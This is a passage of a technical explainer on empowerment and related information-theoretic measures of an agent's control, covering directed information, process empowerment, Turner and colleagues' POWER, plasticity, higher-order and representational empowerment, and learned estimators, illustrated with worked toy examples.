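Each term is the information that the actions so far provide about the newest observation, beyond what the earlier observations already provide. In the lamp game, the coin is the first observation and the lamp is the second. The agent's actions provide no information about the coin, so the first term is 0. Once the coin is known, the button determines the lamp, so the second term is 1 bit if the agent presses the buttons at random.

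Unlike mutual information, directed information can separate influence from reaction. Under a conservation law that James and Peter Massey proved in 2005, the mutual information between the action and observation sequences equals the sum of the directed information in each direction. For the man who opens his umbrella whenever it rains, all the shared information flows from the rain to the umbrella.

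Abel and colleagues express Capdepuy's version of empowerment as the largest directed information that any agent in a given class can achieve. Unlike the original definition, it counts every observation, not only the last. They state that it reduces to the original when the class contains only open-loop agents, but the lamp game is a counterexample. In that game, an open-loop agent that presses buttons at random achieves 1 bit of directed information, while the original definition gives 0. The values differ because directed information measures the dependence between the button and the lamp with the coin already known.

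### Crossing a windy bridge

Salge and colleagues noted in 2013 that nearly all existing calculations were open-loop. A more recent closed-loop version comes from Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*. They let every action depend on the whole history of states and actions so far, and define process empowerment as

$$E_{\text{proc}}(s)=\max I(S_n;\;S_1,\dots,S_{n-1},A_0,\dots,A_{n-1}\mid S_0=s),$$

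where the maximum is over all such reactive policies. They compute it with an extension of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm that updates the policy for each time step in turn.

The paper's main test is a grid in which a narrow bridge, three cells long, leads from a cramped area to a large open one. There is water on both sides of the bridge, and an agent that falls in can no longer affect anything. Wind gives each move a 30 per cent chance of sending the agent to a random neighbouring cell instead. An agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions across the bridge will often end up in the water, so open-loop empowerment decreases towards the middle of the bridge and rises again only near the far side. An agent that greedily maximises open-loop empowerment therefore stays in the cramped area. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge because a reactive agent can correct its course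 after each gust.

Without wind the two measures agree, because an agent in a deterministic world can work out in advance everything it would learn on the way. The gap between them grows as the noise increases.

However, not all of that gap is necessarily control. Tiomkin and colleagues point out that their formula also counts information that the observed states carry about the end state, including the effects of noise. Suppose the buttons in the lamp game are disconnected, so that the lamp lights when the coin lands heads. The agent now has no control over the lamp, but the coin still predicts it perfectly, so process empowerment is still 1 bit.

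| Measure | Lamp depends on coin and button | Lamp depends on coin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop sequences | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Skills | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Directed information | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Process empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Tiomkin and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to exclude such noise could keep the reactive policies but drop the observed states from the logarithm in the formula. They kept the states because their algorithm can handle that version. Dropping them would also undercount control in the original lamp game, giving at most 0.12 bits, because it is hard to predict the lamp from the button without knowing the coin.

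### When to read the outcome

A fixed horizon can also give strange results. Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two side rooms and must move at every step. From the hall it can enter either room, and from either room it can only return to the hall. After one step it could be in either room, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After two steps it is always back in the hall, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object that empowerment can keep alternating in this way as the horizon grows, so it may have no long-run value.

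Ji and colleagues instead use the state at a random stopping time. The probability of stopping after each step is $1-\gamma$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The stopping time is usually one or two steps with $\gamma=0.5$, and about 20 steps on average with $\gamma=0.95$. In a grid with two areas joined by a narrow door, the states with the most potential empowerment at $\gamma=0.5$ were the door and the centre of each area. At $\gamma=0.95$ they were around the door, from which an agent can quickly reach either side.

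This definition also has a geometric interpretation. Each policy that the agent could follow from $s$ gives a probability distribution $p$ over where it will be when the clock stops. Now choose a single distribution $q$ that is as close as possible to all of them. *The Geometry of Empowerment* includes a proof that

$$E_{\text{pot}}(s)=\min_{q}\,\max_{p}\,D(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference as $d(a)$ in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. Potential empowerment is therefore a kind of radius, namely the distance from the best central guess to the furthest distributions that the agent can produce. For the agent between two rooms in the earlier example, the best guess gives each room probability one half, and "always left" and "always right" are each 1 bit away from it.

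A state with a large radius need not be in the middle of the map. Ji and colleagues simulated a grid with a key that opened extra areas. The state with the most potential empowerment was being at the centre of the grid while holding the key, so an agent seeking that state fetched the key first.

Potential empowerment can also be interpreted in terms of repeated attempts. Suppose four skills each lead to a different room without fail. An agent that picks a skill at random on every attempt needs four attempts on average to reach a particular room, whereas one that picks the right skill needs one. The base-2 logarithm of this four-to-one ratio gives a potential empowerment of 2 bits. When outcomes are uncertain, potential empowerment is the average of such logarithms for the best set of skills.

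### Control over the path

Reading the state at a random time removes the alternation, but Turner and colleagues have another counterexample. In it, two states have the same empowerment at every horizon even though one gives more control over the path.

Suppose a traveller picks one of two towns for lunch and then settles permanently in one of two hotels. In one country, each town has a road to only one hotel, a different hotel for each town. In another, each town has roads to both. In both countries, the traveller can be in either of two places at lunchtime and either of two places afterwards, so empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But a traveller who prefers the food in the western town and the bed in the eastern hotel can be sure of having both only in the second country.

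A reading taken at a random time doesn't distinguish the two countries either. It shows the town or the hotel but never both, so it can't show that the traveller could choose them independently.

Counting whole trajectories distinguishes the two countries. The first offers two journeys and the second offers four, so the values are 1 bit and 2 bits. Turner and colleagues suggest a similar fix, using the trajectories produced by stationary policies, which always treat the same state in the same way.

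The restriction to stationary policies matters a lot. Someone in a room with one light switch, who can flip it or leave it once a second, can make the light follow any of $2^{60}$ patterns in a minute. Counting trajectories gives 60 bits, even though the light can only end up on or off. A person who follows a deterministic stationary policy can produce just three patterns from a dark room, or 1.58 bits: leave the light off, turn it on and leave it on, or keep flipping it. Counting trajectories does answer the counterexample, but without a restriction of this kind, an agent could get a high score through pointless actions like flipping a switch back and forth.

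### POWER

Turner and colleagues preferred to start from a different idea, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They draw a reward function $R$ at random, which assigns a number to every state, and work out how well the agent could do from $s$ if that were its goal. Their measure, written POWER in capitals, averages over the draws:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

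Here $V^*_R$ is the largest total reward that any policy can collect, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't change. The factor in front turns the total into a weighted average of the reward per step.

If the states' rewards are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If it can stay in one state but must return after each visit to the other, its POWER is about 0.58 when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma=0.5$, the traveller has a POWER of 0.62 in the first country and 0.67 in the second, which offers more control over the journey.

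POWER and empowerment also treat unreliable options differently. For example, one agent might have two doors, each of which always leads to its own room, while another has three doors, each of which leads to its own room 85 per cent of the time and to each of the other two rooms 7.5 per cent of the time. If both agents stay in the room they reach, the agent with two doors has more empowerment (1 bit against 0.83), but the agent with three has more POWER (0.69 against 0.67), because the extra option makes up for the chance of ending up in the wrong room.

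Ji and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they asked whether empowerment prepares an agent for goals it doesn't know yet. They proved that in a world with finitely many states, the information a set of skills carries guarantees a minimum average reward once the agent learns the goal and picks the best skill. The proof assumes random goals that favour no state in advance. Even then, a state with more empowerment is not necessarily a better place to wait for the goal, and with continuous states the guarantee fails. A robot that can put a grain of sand on any of a million points within one millimetre has about 20 bits of control, but if rewards vary smoothly from place to place, every point is worth nearly the same.

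POWER also depends on an arbitrary choice, the distribution of goals. If the only possible goal is to reach a particular dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues deal with this by proving results that hold for most distributions, including theorems about when optimal policies tend to seek power.

POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define another version that uses only policies the agent knows how to find. Potential empowerment has the same problem, because it treats anyone who can turn a safe's dial as able to open the safe, even without knowing the combination. Effective empowerment counts only what the agent can do with its existing skills.

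### Which variables count

A prisoner with 100 distinguishable coins can lay each one heads up or tails up, which gives him 100 bits of control over the coins. A free person who can travel to any of a million places has about 20 bits of control over her location. If every variable counts, the prisoner is far more empowered.

The original definition counts only outcomes that the agent's sensors can detect, but this doesn't exclude the prisoner's coins if he can see them. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues chose the variables themselves. In Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials and makes tools, they counted only the contents of the player's inventory. If they had counted health and hunger, the agent would have received credit for controlling their exact values, even through a skill that lowered its own health.

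They made similar choices in two simulations of physical tasks. In one, a four-legged robot shares an arena with a ball. They ran it once counting all 42 variables, including joint angles, and once counting only the ball's position. In the other, a gripper handles three cubes, and they counted only the cubes' nine coordinates. The agents could still observe everything else and use it to decide how to act.

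Counting only selected outcomes is a reasonable way to stop an agent from seeking control over trivial things, but it brings back some of the designer's preferences, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had hoped to avoid. If an agent gets credit only for moving a ball, for example, the designer has already decided that the ball is what matters, even though the agent has no explicit goal.

### The influence of the world on the agent

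Empowerment measures the flow of information from actions to observations. Abel and colleagues define plasticity as the flow in the other direction, or how much an agent's observations influence what it does:

$$\mathfrak{P}=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\, I(O_{a:b}\to A_{c:d}).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of environments the agent might face, $O_{a:b}$ is the sequence of observations from time $a$ to time $b$, and $A_{c:d}$ is the sequence of actions from time $c$ to time $d$. The definition uses an extension of directed information in which the two time windows can have different lengths and starting points. An agent that always acts the same way, or follows a script, has zero plasticity.

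"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. The proof relies on a symmetry between the two. An agent turns a history into a new action, possibly at random, and an environment turns a history into a new observation in the same way. Swapping the names turns the agent's observations into the environment's actions, and the formula for one quantity into the formula for the other. When Alice and Bob play poker, Bob observes Alice's moves, so her influence on him (her empowerment) equals his responsiveness to her (his plasticity).

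Oddly, this means an agent has zero plasticity in any deterministic environment. A student who learns Greek from a printed textbook would have no plasticity with respect to the book, because its contents couldn't have been different. Abel and colleagues suggest that measuring the influence on an agent's memory or internal state instead of on its actions could avoid this when the agent's memory is limited.

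There is also a proven tradeoff between plasticity and empowerment. By the conservation law, the two flows add up to the mutual information between the actions and the observations, given everything that happened earlier. This total can't exceed the information that either sequence can carry. If an agent presses one of two buttons ten times, for example, its actions can carry at most 10 bits, so the more bits flow from observations to actions, the fewer can flow from actions to observations.

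In the lamp game, for example, an agent that always presses the button matching the coin has a plasticity of 1 bit and an empowerment of 0, since the lamp never lights. An agent that presses at random has a plasticity of 0 and an empowerment of 1 bit. One that matches the coin nine times in ten has 0.53 bits of plasticity and 0.47 bits of empowerment.

The theorem is narrower than Abel and colleagues suggest when they summarize it by saying that an agent with full control of its world can't also be surprised by it. Both quantities have to refer to the same agent in the same environment, so the theorem applies to effective empowerment, not potential empowerment. In the lamp game, even an agent that always copies the coin has 1 bit of potential empowerment. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the sum, so an agent can be low on both.

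Both quantities must also cover the same two windows of time, so an agent can have high plasticity in one period and high empowerment in another. Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At the left end, the lever does nothing and the light flickers at random. At the right end, the lever controls the light completely. The mouse could have high plasticity in the morning at the left end, where the light can influence its behaviour, and high empowerment in the afternoon at the right end.

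## What is higher-order empowerment?

No paper appears to define "higher-order empowerment" or the related term "second-order empowerment", although several researchers have extended the original measure under other names, such as "hierarchical empowerment", "empowerment gain" and "representational empowerment". The phrase is still a convenient label for ideas in which an agent collects, changes or controls empowerment itself.

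An agent can spend its time in states with high empowerment, have a choice about how much empowerment it will have, or gain empowerment by picking up a tool or learning a skill. These differ in roughly the same way as earning a lot over a lifetime, being able to choose how much to earn, and getting a raise.

### Accumulating empowerment

Empowerment attaches a number to a state, and an agent needs some further rule to turn those numbers into behaviour. The simplest is to choose the action whose next state has the highest expected empowerment:

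$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,E_n(s').$$

The greedy pendulum controllers follow this rule. The agent compares only the states it could reach with its next move, but the horizon $n$ used to compute their empowerment can be long. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), for example, the agent compares the 15-step empowerment of the states one step ahead.

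The rule averages over chance outcomes, which makes the agent surprisingly tolerant of risk. Suppose one action leads to a state with 4 bits of empowerment (sixteen options) half the time and kills the agent the other half. Its expected value is 2 bits, so the agent would be indifferent between this action and one that always leads to a state with 2 bits (four options).

The next-state rule also has no patience. An agent that follows it won't pass through a cramped corridor to reach a better room on the other side, unless the horizon is long enough for the room to affect the corridor's own empowerment. Ji and colleagues use a more far-sighted objective in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. Their agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the discounted sum of potential empowerment over time,

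$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,E_{\text{pot}}(s_t)\Big].$$

Here empowerment plays the part of a reward that the agent collects at every step. The largest total available from a state, $V(s)$, satisfies a Bellman equation, the recursive kind of equation behind most reinforcement learning:

$$V(s)=E_{\text{pot}}(s)+\gamma\max_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

*A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) generalises this approach to agents that pursue an ordinary reward and empowerment together.

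To see what the sum adds, suppose an agent has 2 bits of empowerment in a hall and 1 bit in each of the two cells of a corridor. At the far end is a room with a key that opens several doors, and once there the agent has 3 bits for as long as it stays. Under the next-state rule it never enters the corridor, because 1 bit is less than 2. Under the discounted sum, it compares what it would collect from the next step onwards:

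- If it stays in the hall, it collects $2\gamma+2\gamma^2+2\gamma^3+\dots$
- If it goes for the key, it collects $\gamma+\gamma^2+3\gamma^3+3\gamma^4+\dots$

Going is better when $\gamma^2$ is more than one half, which means $\gamma$ above about 0.71. With $\gamma=0.9$ the totals are 18 bits for staying and 23.6 for going, and with $\gamma=0.5$ they are 2 and 1.5. So an agent with a high enough $\gamma$ fetches the key even though nobody has rewarded it for having one. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, a simulated agent following this objective started at the bottom of a hallway and fetched a key from the top.

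The formula has one timescale for how far into the future each empowerment value extends and another for how long the agent goes on collecting those values. Ji and colleagues use the same $\gamma$ for both, but the two timescales can differ, and lengthening them has different effects.

In the maze of a hundred cells, for example, every cell has the same empowerment over a hundred-step horizon. But if the agent adds up its one-step empowerment over time, discounted by $\gamma=0.9$ per step, the total is 23.2 bits from a crossroads where it can stay and 21.9 bits from a neighboring dead end. The dead end's total is lower because the agent has less control while it is there, even though it could later go anywhere.

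The discounted sum also converges in cases where empowerment itself does not as the horizon grows. In the hall with two side rooms, for example, empowerment alternates between 1 bit and 0. One-step empowerment is 1 bit in the hall and 0 in the side rooms, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the discounted sum is 5.3 bits from the hall and 4.7 from either room.

A third difference is that accumulation can require less computation. It can avoid some of the exponential growth in action sequences by computing short-horizon empowerment for each state, then using the Bellman equation to combine the values over a much longer period.

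However, an agent that accumulates potential empowerment never has a reason to use it. The hiker on the summit accumulates the most by staying there. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues therefore train one policy to gather empowerment and a set of skill policies to "spend" it. In Crafter, for instance, the gathering policy collects materials and makes tools, and the skills then use them.

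### Two states with the same empowerment

None of this captures the difference between having a lot of empowerment and being able to choose how much to have. A small deterministic world shows the difference. From state P, the agent can move to any of three states, which have one, two and four successors respectively. From state Q, it can also move to any of three states, but each of these has four successors. No two of these states share a successor, and the agent can't leave a successor once it reaches one.

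The agent can reach three states in one step from either P or Q, so one-step empowerment is $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits at both. In two steps it can reach $1+2+4=7$ states from P and $4+4+4=12$ from Q, so two-step empowerment is 2.81 bits at P and 3.58 bits at Q.

Now suppose the agent follows the next-state rule with a horizon of one. The states after P have 0, 1 and 2 bits of empowerment, and the states after Q have 2 bits each, so the best available is 2 bits in both cases. The discounted sum is also the same for P and Q, because the agent is stuck after two steps and gains no more empowerment. With $\gamma=0.9$, the sum is $1.58+0.9\times 2=3.38$ bits.

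The agent's control over its own level of empowerment differs between P and Q. From P, it can choose to have 0, 1 or 2 bits of empowerment after its next move, and a choice among three levels amounts to 1.58 bits. From Q, it will have 2 bits whatever it does, so it has no control over its level.

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| One-step empowerment | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Two-step empowerment | 2.81 | 3.58 |
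| Best next-state empowerment | 2 | 2 |
| Discounted sum, $\gamma=0.9$ | 3.38 | 3.38 |
| Control over next-state empowerment | 1.58 | 0 |

Two-step empowerment ranks Q above P, while control over empowerment ranks P above Q. It is hard to argue that P is better, since an agent in Q gives up only the option of having less control. But the two numbers in the last row measure a real feature of the agent's situation that the other rows leave out.

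### Control over one's own empowerment

The general formula for that last row takes the original definition and replaces the future state with the future state's empowerment:

$$C_{m,n}(s)=\max_{p(a^m)} I\big(A^m;\,E_n(S_{t+m})\mid S_t=s\big).$$

The agent acts for $m$ steps, and the outcome is its $n$-step empowerment at the end. This is probably the most literal reading of "second-order empowerment", but it is constructed by analogy and is not an established measure.

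$C_{m,n}(s)$ can never be larger than ordinary $m$-step empowerment. The reason is the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory according to which processing a signal can't add information about its source:

1. The level $E_n(S_{t+m})$ is a function of the state $S_{t+m}$. Anyone who knows the state can work out the level, though not always the other way round.
2. So for any choice of action probabilities, the level carries at most as much information about the actions as the state does: $I(A^m;E_n(S_{t+m})\mid s)\le I(A^m;S_{t+m}\mid s)$.
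3. The right-hand side is at most $E_m(s)$, because $E_m(s)$ is its largest possible value. The same limit must hold for the largest value of the left-hand side.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues reason similarly that an agent's capacity to influence the end state is no larger than its capacity to influence the whole trajectory, since the end state is part of the trajectory. In the example, P reaches the limit because its three next states all have different levels, while Q falls as far below the limit as possible because its next states all have the same level.

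In a deterministic world, a second limit is that an agent can't have $k$ bits of control over its empowerment level unless at least one of the levels it can choose is $k$ bits or higher. This is because each level is the base-2 logarithm of a whole number of reachable states. For example, eight different levels require eight different numbers of reachable states, so the largest number must be at least 8 and the highest level at least 3 bits.

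This reassurance does not hold when there is noise. For example, eight rooms might each have a button panel that barely works, with capacities of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.08 bits. An agent that can enter any of the rooms has 3 bits of control over its future empowerment, yet it will have almost no control once inside. To avoid this, one would have to treat nearly equal levels of empowerment as the same, which means choosing a resolution, as with continuous states in ordinary empowerment.

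The measure also doesn't reflect how much empowerment the agent stands to gain or lose. Suppose a robot can choose whether to plug into a charger. If it plugs in, tomorrow it will have a full battery and 5.93 bits of five-step empowerment on the open grid; otherwise, it will have a flat battery and 0 bits. The robot has 1 bit of control over its empowerment, and it would still have only 1 bit if a full battery let it reach two cells instead of 61. A solar-powered robot in a desert might have 5.93 bits of empowerment every day from tomorrow on, but no control over that level, because the sun charges it whatever it does.

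Maximising $C_{m,n}$ would be a peculiar goal for an agent. The agent would prefer P to Q, and it would value access to a state in which it is helpless, as long as none of its other options was equally bad. For example, it would stay within reach of a cliff edge to keep its options varied. The measure is more useful for describing whether an agent's level of control depends on its own decisions or on circumstances. The solar-powered robot shows that either kind of agent can have a high level of control.

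The construction can be extended beyond the second order. Suppose an agent at state R can move to either P or Q. Both have 1.58 bits of one-step empowerment, so at R the agent has no control over its next level of empowerment. But P gives it 1.58 bits of control over the level after that and Q gives it none, so at R the agent has 1 bit of control over how much control it will have over its empowerment. An agent can therefore have third-order control without second-order control. It is unclear whether anything in nature is sensitive to third-order control. A more practical variation uses the second-order formula with another agent's empowerment as the outcome, to measure one agent's power over another.

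### Gains from new abilities

Salge and colleagues open *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. One way to answer is to compute empowerment with and without the corkscrew. The difference is the empowerment gain. Suppose a man with a bottle of wine can either leave it sealed or smash it. These two possible outcomes give him 1 bit of empowerment. With a corkscrew he can also open the bottle, and three outcomes give him 1.58 bits, so the corkscrew's gain is 0.58 bits. A second corkscrew adds nothing unless the first one might break.

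The gain from an ability depends on what other abilities the agent has. Suppose a safe stands in a locked room. Someone with the combination but no key to the room can't do anything new, so the combination's gain is 0 bits. Someone with the key can be inside or outside, which is 1 bit. Someone with both can reach three situations (outside, inside with the safe shut, and inside with the safe open), so the combination's gain is 0.58 bits once they have the key. An agent that acquires abilities one at a time by their immediate gain would learn the combination only after it had the key.

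It might seem that an agent that seeks gains would behave differently from one that seeks high levels. Mostly it wouldn't. Suppose the agent's reward at each step is the change in its empowerment, $E(s_{t+1})-E(s_t)$, and write $V$ for the discounted sum of the levels themselves. Over an unlimited future, regrouping the terms gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[E(s_{t+1})-E(s_t)\big]=\frac{(1-\gamma)V-E(s_0)}{\gamma}.$$

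The agent can't change its starting state $s_0$, so any policy that maximizes $V$ also maximizes the discounted total of gains. An agent rewarded for becoming more empowered will therefore fetch the same keys as one rewarded for being empowered.

This equivalence holds if the state includes everything that affects the agent's empowerment. Knowledge and skill are harder to include than a key in the agent's hand. The agent in the hall with four doors has skills that lead to only three of the rooms. If it learns to reach the fourth, its effective empowerment rises from 1.5 bits to 2, but its potential empowerment stays at 2 bits. This is because practice improves only what the agent's own behaviours achieve, whereas a tool such as a corkscrew increases what any behaviour could achieve from the agent's state. An agent that maximises only potential empowerment therefore has a reason to pick up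 tools but no reason to practise.

Thomas Ringstrom's *Reward is not Necessary* (2022) proposes replacing reward with gains in what he calls hierarchical empowerment. Over a lifetime, an organism has to keep track of more and more things, such as where it is, what it carries and how hungry it is. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024. Ringstrom argues that nobody could assign sensible rewards to all of these combinations in advance.

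The building blocks are functions that take the state and time at which an agent starts on a goal and return the states and times at which it could finish. An agent can chain these functions to plan with whole goals, such as "get to the well", instead of single steps. It can also link events in the outside world to changes in its body, since getting to the well changes its thirst. Ringstrom defines empowerment on these combined, higher-level transitions, and has the agent plan towards distant states that would increase it. For example, a canteen would be a worthwhile goal for a desert traveller because it changes how far she can walk before she has to drink, so she can reach many more combinations of place and bodily condition.

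*Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*, a later workshop paper by Ringstrom, presents this quantity as a source of goals for long-lived agents that never receive a final task. The novelty is that the quantity is meant to identify which projects are worth starting, whereas ordinary empowerment identifies which states are good to be in. Ringstrom's argument is mainly theoretical and concerns what reward can't do in very large state spaces. It leaves open how well such an agent would compete with one that has a reasonable reward function.

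The word "hierarchical" also has a different use in this field. In *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023), it refers to a layered architecture for computing ordinary, first-order empowerment over long horizons.

Empowerment gain can also mean an improvement in the agent's own estimate of its empowerment, as in *Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues, 2021). The agent in that paper explores to discover how much influence it has. This resembles curiosity but is more selective, because the agent is less interested in places where events are random and nothing it does could matter.

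Discovery and control depend on each other in practice, because an agent computes its empowerment from a model of the world, and a bad model gives a bad estimate. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) combines empowerment with information gain, a reward for observations that change the agent's model, by adding or multiplying the two. According to the paper, information gain suits this purpose better than novelty because it rewards the agent for improving the model used to calculate empowerment, while novelty only rewards it for visiting rare states. Information gain also led to more thorough exploration in the paper's experiments.

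### Control over one's own knowledge

The measures above all concern an agent's control over the outside world. In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues at the University of Tübingen (2025) propose applying the formula inside the agent, to measure how well it can reshape what it knows. They call this representational empowerment.

Zhou and colleagues motivate higher-order empowerment with the building game Minecraft. An agent that wants control over its immediate surroundings might put all its effort into a wooden fortress suited to the local forest. If it then finds itself in a desert, the fortress is useless. An agent that had learned about materials and construction techniques could make a new shelter from whatever was available. They argue that building up this kind of knowledge matters more for an agent that will face tasks nobody can foresee.

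In the version given by Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, representational empowerment is

$$\mathcal{R}_T(z)=\max_{p(u)} I(U;\,Z_T\mid Z_0=z).$$

Here $z$ is what the agent currently knows, $U$ is a sequence of $T$ edits to that knowledge (such as adding, removing or refining an item), and $Z_T$ is what it knows afterwards. This is the original definition with edits in place of actions and knowledge in place of the world.

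Suppose an agent that plays melodies has a library of two small programs, one that repeats a note and one that plays a scale, and can make at most one edit. It can leave the library alone, delete either program, or combine the two into a third that plays a repeated scale. That makes four possible libraries, so its representational empowerment is 2 bits.

Zhou and colleagues split the measure into two terms, one that rewards diversity in the libraries the agent could end up with and one that penalizes uncertainty about what each edit will do. They use the second term to explain why an agent shouldn't settle for one enormous program that can generate any melody. Small changes to such a program might alter the music unpredictably, so the agent would have a lot of variety but little control over it.

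In their design, a "curator" maintains the library and an "executor" uses it to solve tasks. After each task, the curator decides how to combine the new knowledge with the old, and its reward is the representational empowerment of the resulting library. This applies the next-state rule to knowledge. For example, the curator might replace separate programs for moving up and down in pitch with a more general "move" program that covers both.

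Counting libraries has the same weakness as counting the prisoner's coins. An agent with 100 useless facts, each of which it can keep or delete, has 100 bits of control over its knowledge, given enough edits. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues consider adding a new program to the library only if it has already been useful in some task.

Dai and colleagues deal with this problem by counting two libraries as different only if the agent could achieve different sets of goals by planning with them. Suppose the melody player can play only what it has a program for, and its one goal is to play a repeated scale. Only one of its four possible libraries lets it do this, so two distinct cases remain and its 2 bits shrink to 1. Mapping a library to its achievable goals is like mapping a state to its level of empowerment in $C_{m,n}$. By the data-processing inequality, it cannot increase the number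 of bits.

The goal-based measure still doesn't distinguish between learning and forgetting. If the melody player also has the goals of playing a repeated note and playing a plain scale, all four libraries give different results and the value goes back up to 2 bits. But in two of the four, the agent has deleted something it needed. As with state P, the value includes the agent's ability to make itself worse off.

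In practice, this problem largely disappears, because Dai and colleagues can't compute the capacity when the agent is free to invent new concepts. They approximate it by giving each candidate concept $\sigma$ a score:

$$\hat V(\sigma)=q(\sigma)\sum_{g}\big[\hat p(g\mid M\cup\{\sigma\})-\hat p(g\mid M)\big]-\lambda c_\sigma.$$

The sum is over sampled goals that the agent can't currently reach but might reach with the concept. For each goal $g$, the bracket is the increase in the agent's success rate when it adds $\sigma$ to its model $M$. The factor $q(\sigma)$ estimates the probability that the concept is valid, and the last term is a penalty for the space it takes up. If a concept has a 90 per cent chance of being valid, raises success on two goals from 0 to 0.8 and from 0 to 0.5, and has a penalty of 0.3, its score is $0.9\times1.3-0.3=0.87$. The agent keeps the concept if the score is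 positive and the successes are reliable.

This score is an empowerment gain with a penalty. It gives no credit for the ability to break things, and it is no longer a channel capacity. In one experiment, a large language model proposed concepts for a planning program, and the score decided which to keep. The resulting libraries were smaller than those of the competing methods and transferred better to new tasks, and the advantage vanished when Dai and colleagues removed the score. This is good evidence that agents should keep only the concepts that make new goals reachable. Because the score differs from channel capacity, the experiment is weaker evidence that agents should maximise the number of ways they could edit their own knowledge.

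Dai and colleagues came closer to testing the capacity itself in an experiment with a fixed set of options, because they could calculate it exactly. Simulated agents had to work out the causal rules linking a set of flasks, each with a temperature, a colour and a weight. They could observe the flasks at a coarse, medium or fine level of detail. Finer observations were noisier, so the most detailed view was not always the best for reaching a goal. Choosing the level of detail by representational empowerment helped the agents find the structure they needed, and carry it over to later tasks, more than choosing how to explore did.

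### Whether ordinary empowerment already covers this

The forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* claims that drives for knowledge and curiosity already follow from plain empowerment. This is plausible because understanding the world better lets an agent do more later, which should give an agent that looks far enough ahead a reason to learn. On this view, higher-order empowerment is first-order empowerment with a longer horizon and doesn't need a separate name.

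Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, reach a similar position from the study of living bodies. They note that an agent's sensors, its muscles or motors, and even its decision-making process are part of the physical world. An animal can lose a limb, and a simulated agent might need some resource to keep its eyesight. If the state includes all of this, new abilities are new states, and an agent that accumulates empowerment will seek them as it would any others. They also observe that maximising short-term empowerment generally requires different actions from maximising long-term empowerment, and describe an organism's problem as "multiscale" empowerment maximisation, over many time horizons at once.

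A difficulty arises when potential empowerment is computed from how the world really works rather than from what the agent believes. The prisoner who has never tried his unlocked cell door already has potential empowerment that includes everything outside the cell. Learning that the door is open doesn't increase it, so it gives him no reason to find out.

If he works from his beliefs instead, the answer depends on how sure he is that the door is locked. Suppose he has 1 bit of empowerment in the cell, would have 5 bits outside, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the door is unlocked. If he tries it, his expected empowerment after the next step is $0.1\times5+0.9\times1=1.4$ bits, compared with 1 bit if he doesn't, so he will try the door even under the next-state rule. If he is certain that the door is locked, both choices give him 1 bit, and he will stay where he is unless something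 other than empowerment, such as curiosity, makes him try it.

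## How can empowerment be estimated when the world is unknown or too large?

A robot that sees through a camera has no list of the states it could be in. Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels can take $2^{400}$ forms, or about $10^{120}$, so the robot will rarely see the same one twice. It also doesn't know the outcome probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$. It has only a record of what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs the probabilities and a list of outcomes, so the robot can't use it.

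### Two searches, one inside the other

The inner search looks for the behaviour that carries the most information into the future from a single state. This behaviour can be a distribution over action sequences or a set of skills. Without the outcome probabilities, the agent can only try a behaviour, estimate how much information it carries, and adjust it.

The outer search repeats the inner search for every state, because an agent that seeks empowerment has to compare the places it could go. A maze of a hundred cells requires a hundred inner searches, but when the states are camera images, there are too many to search one at a time. Researchers usually train a neural network instead, which can give an answer for any state it takes as input, including those that were not in its training data. They call this amortisation because the computation used for training is spread over all later uses.

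Errors in the inner search carry over to the outer one. If an agent has practised a lot in one room and hardly at all in the next, it will estimate higher empowerment for the first room even if the two are identical.

### Guessing the skill from the outcome

Most learned estimators rely on the symmetry of mutual information. The information that a skill $Z$ gives about the later state $S_+$ equals the information that the later state gives about the skill:

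$$I(Z;S_+\mid s)=H(Z\mid s)-H(Z\mid S_+,s).$$

The first term is easy, because the agent itself sets the probabilities of its skills. The second depends on $p(z\mid s_+,s)$, the true probability that skill $z$ was the one that led to $s_+$. The agent doesn't know this, so it trains a network, the decoder, to make a guess $q(z\mid s_+,s)$. With the guess in place of the truth, the estimate is

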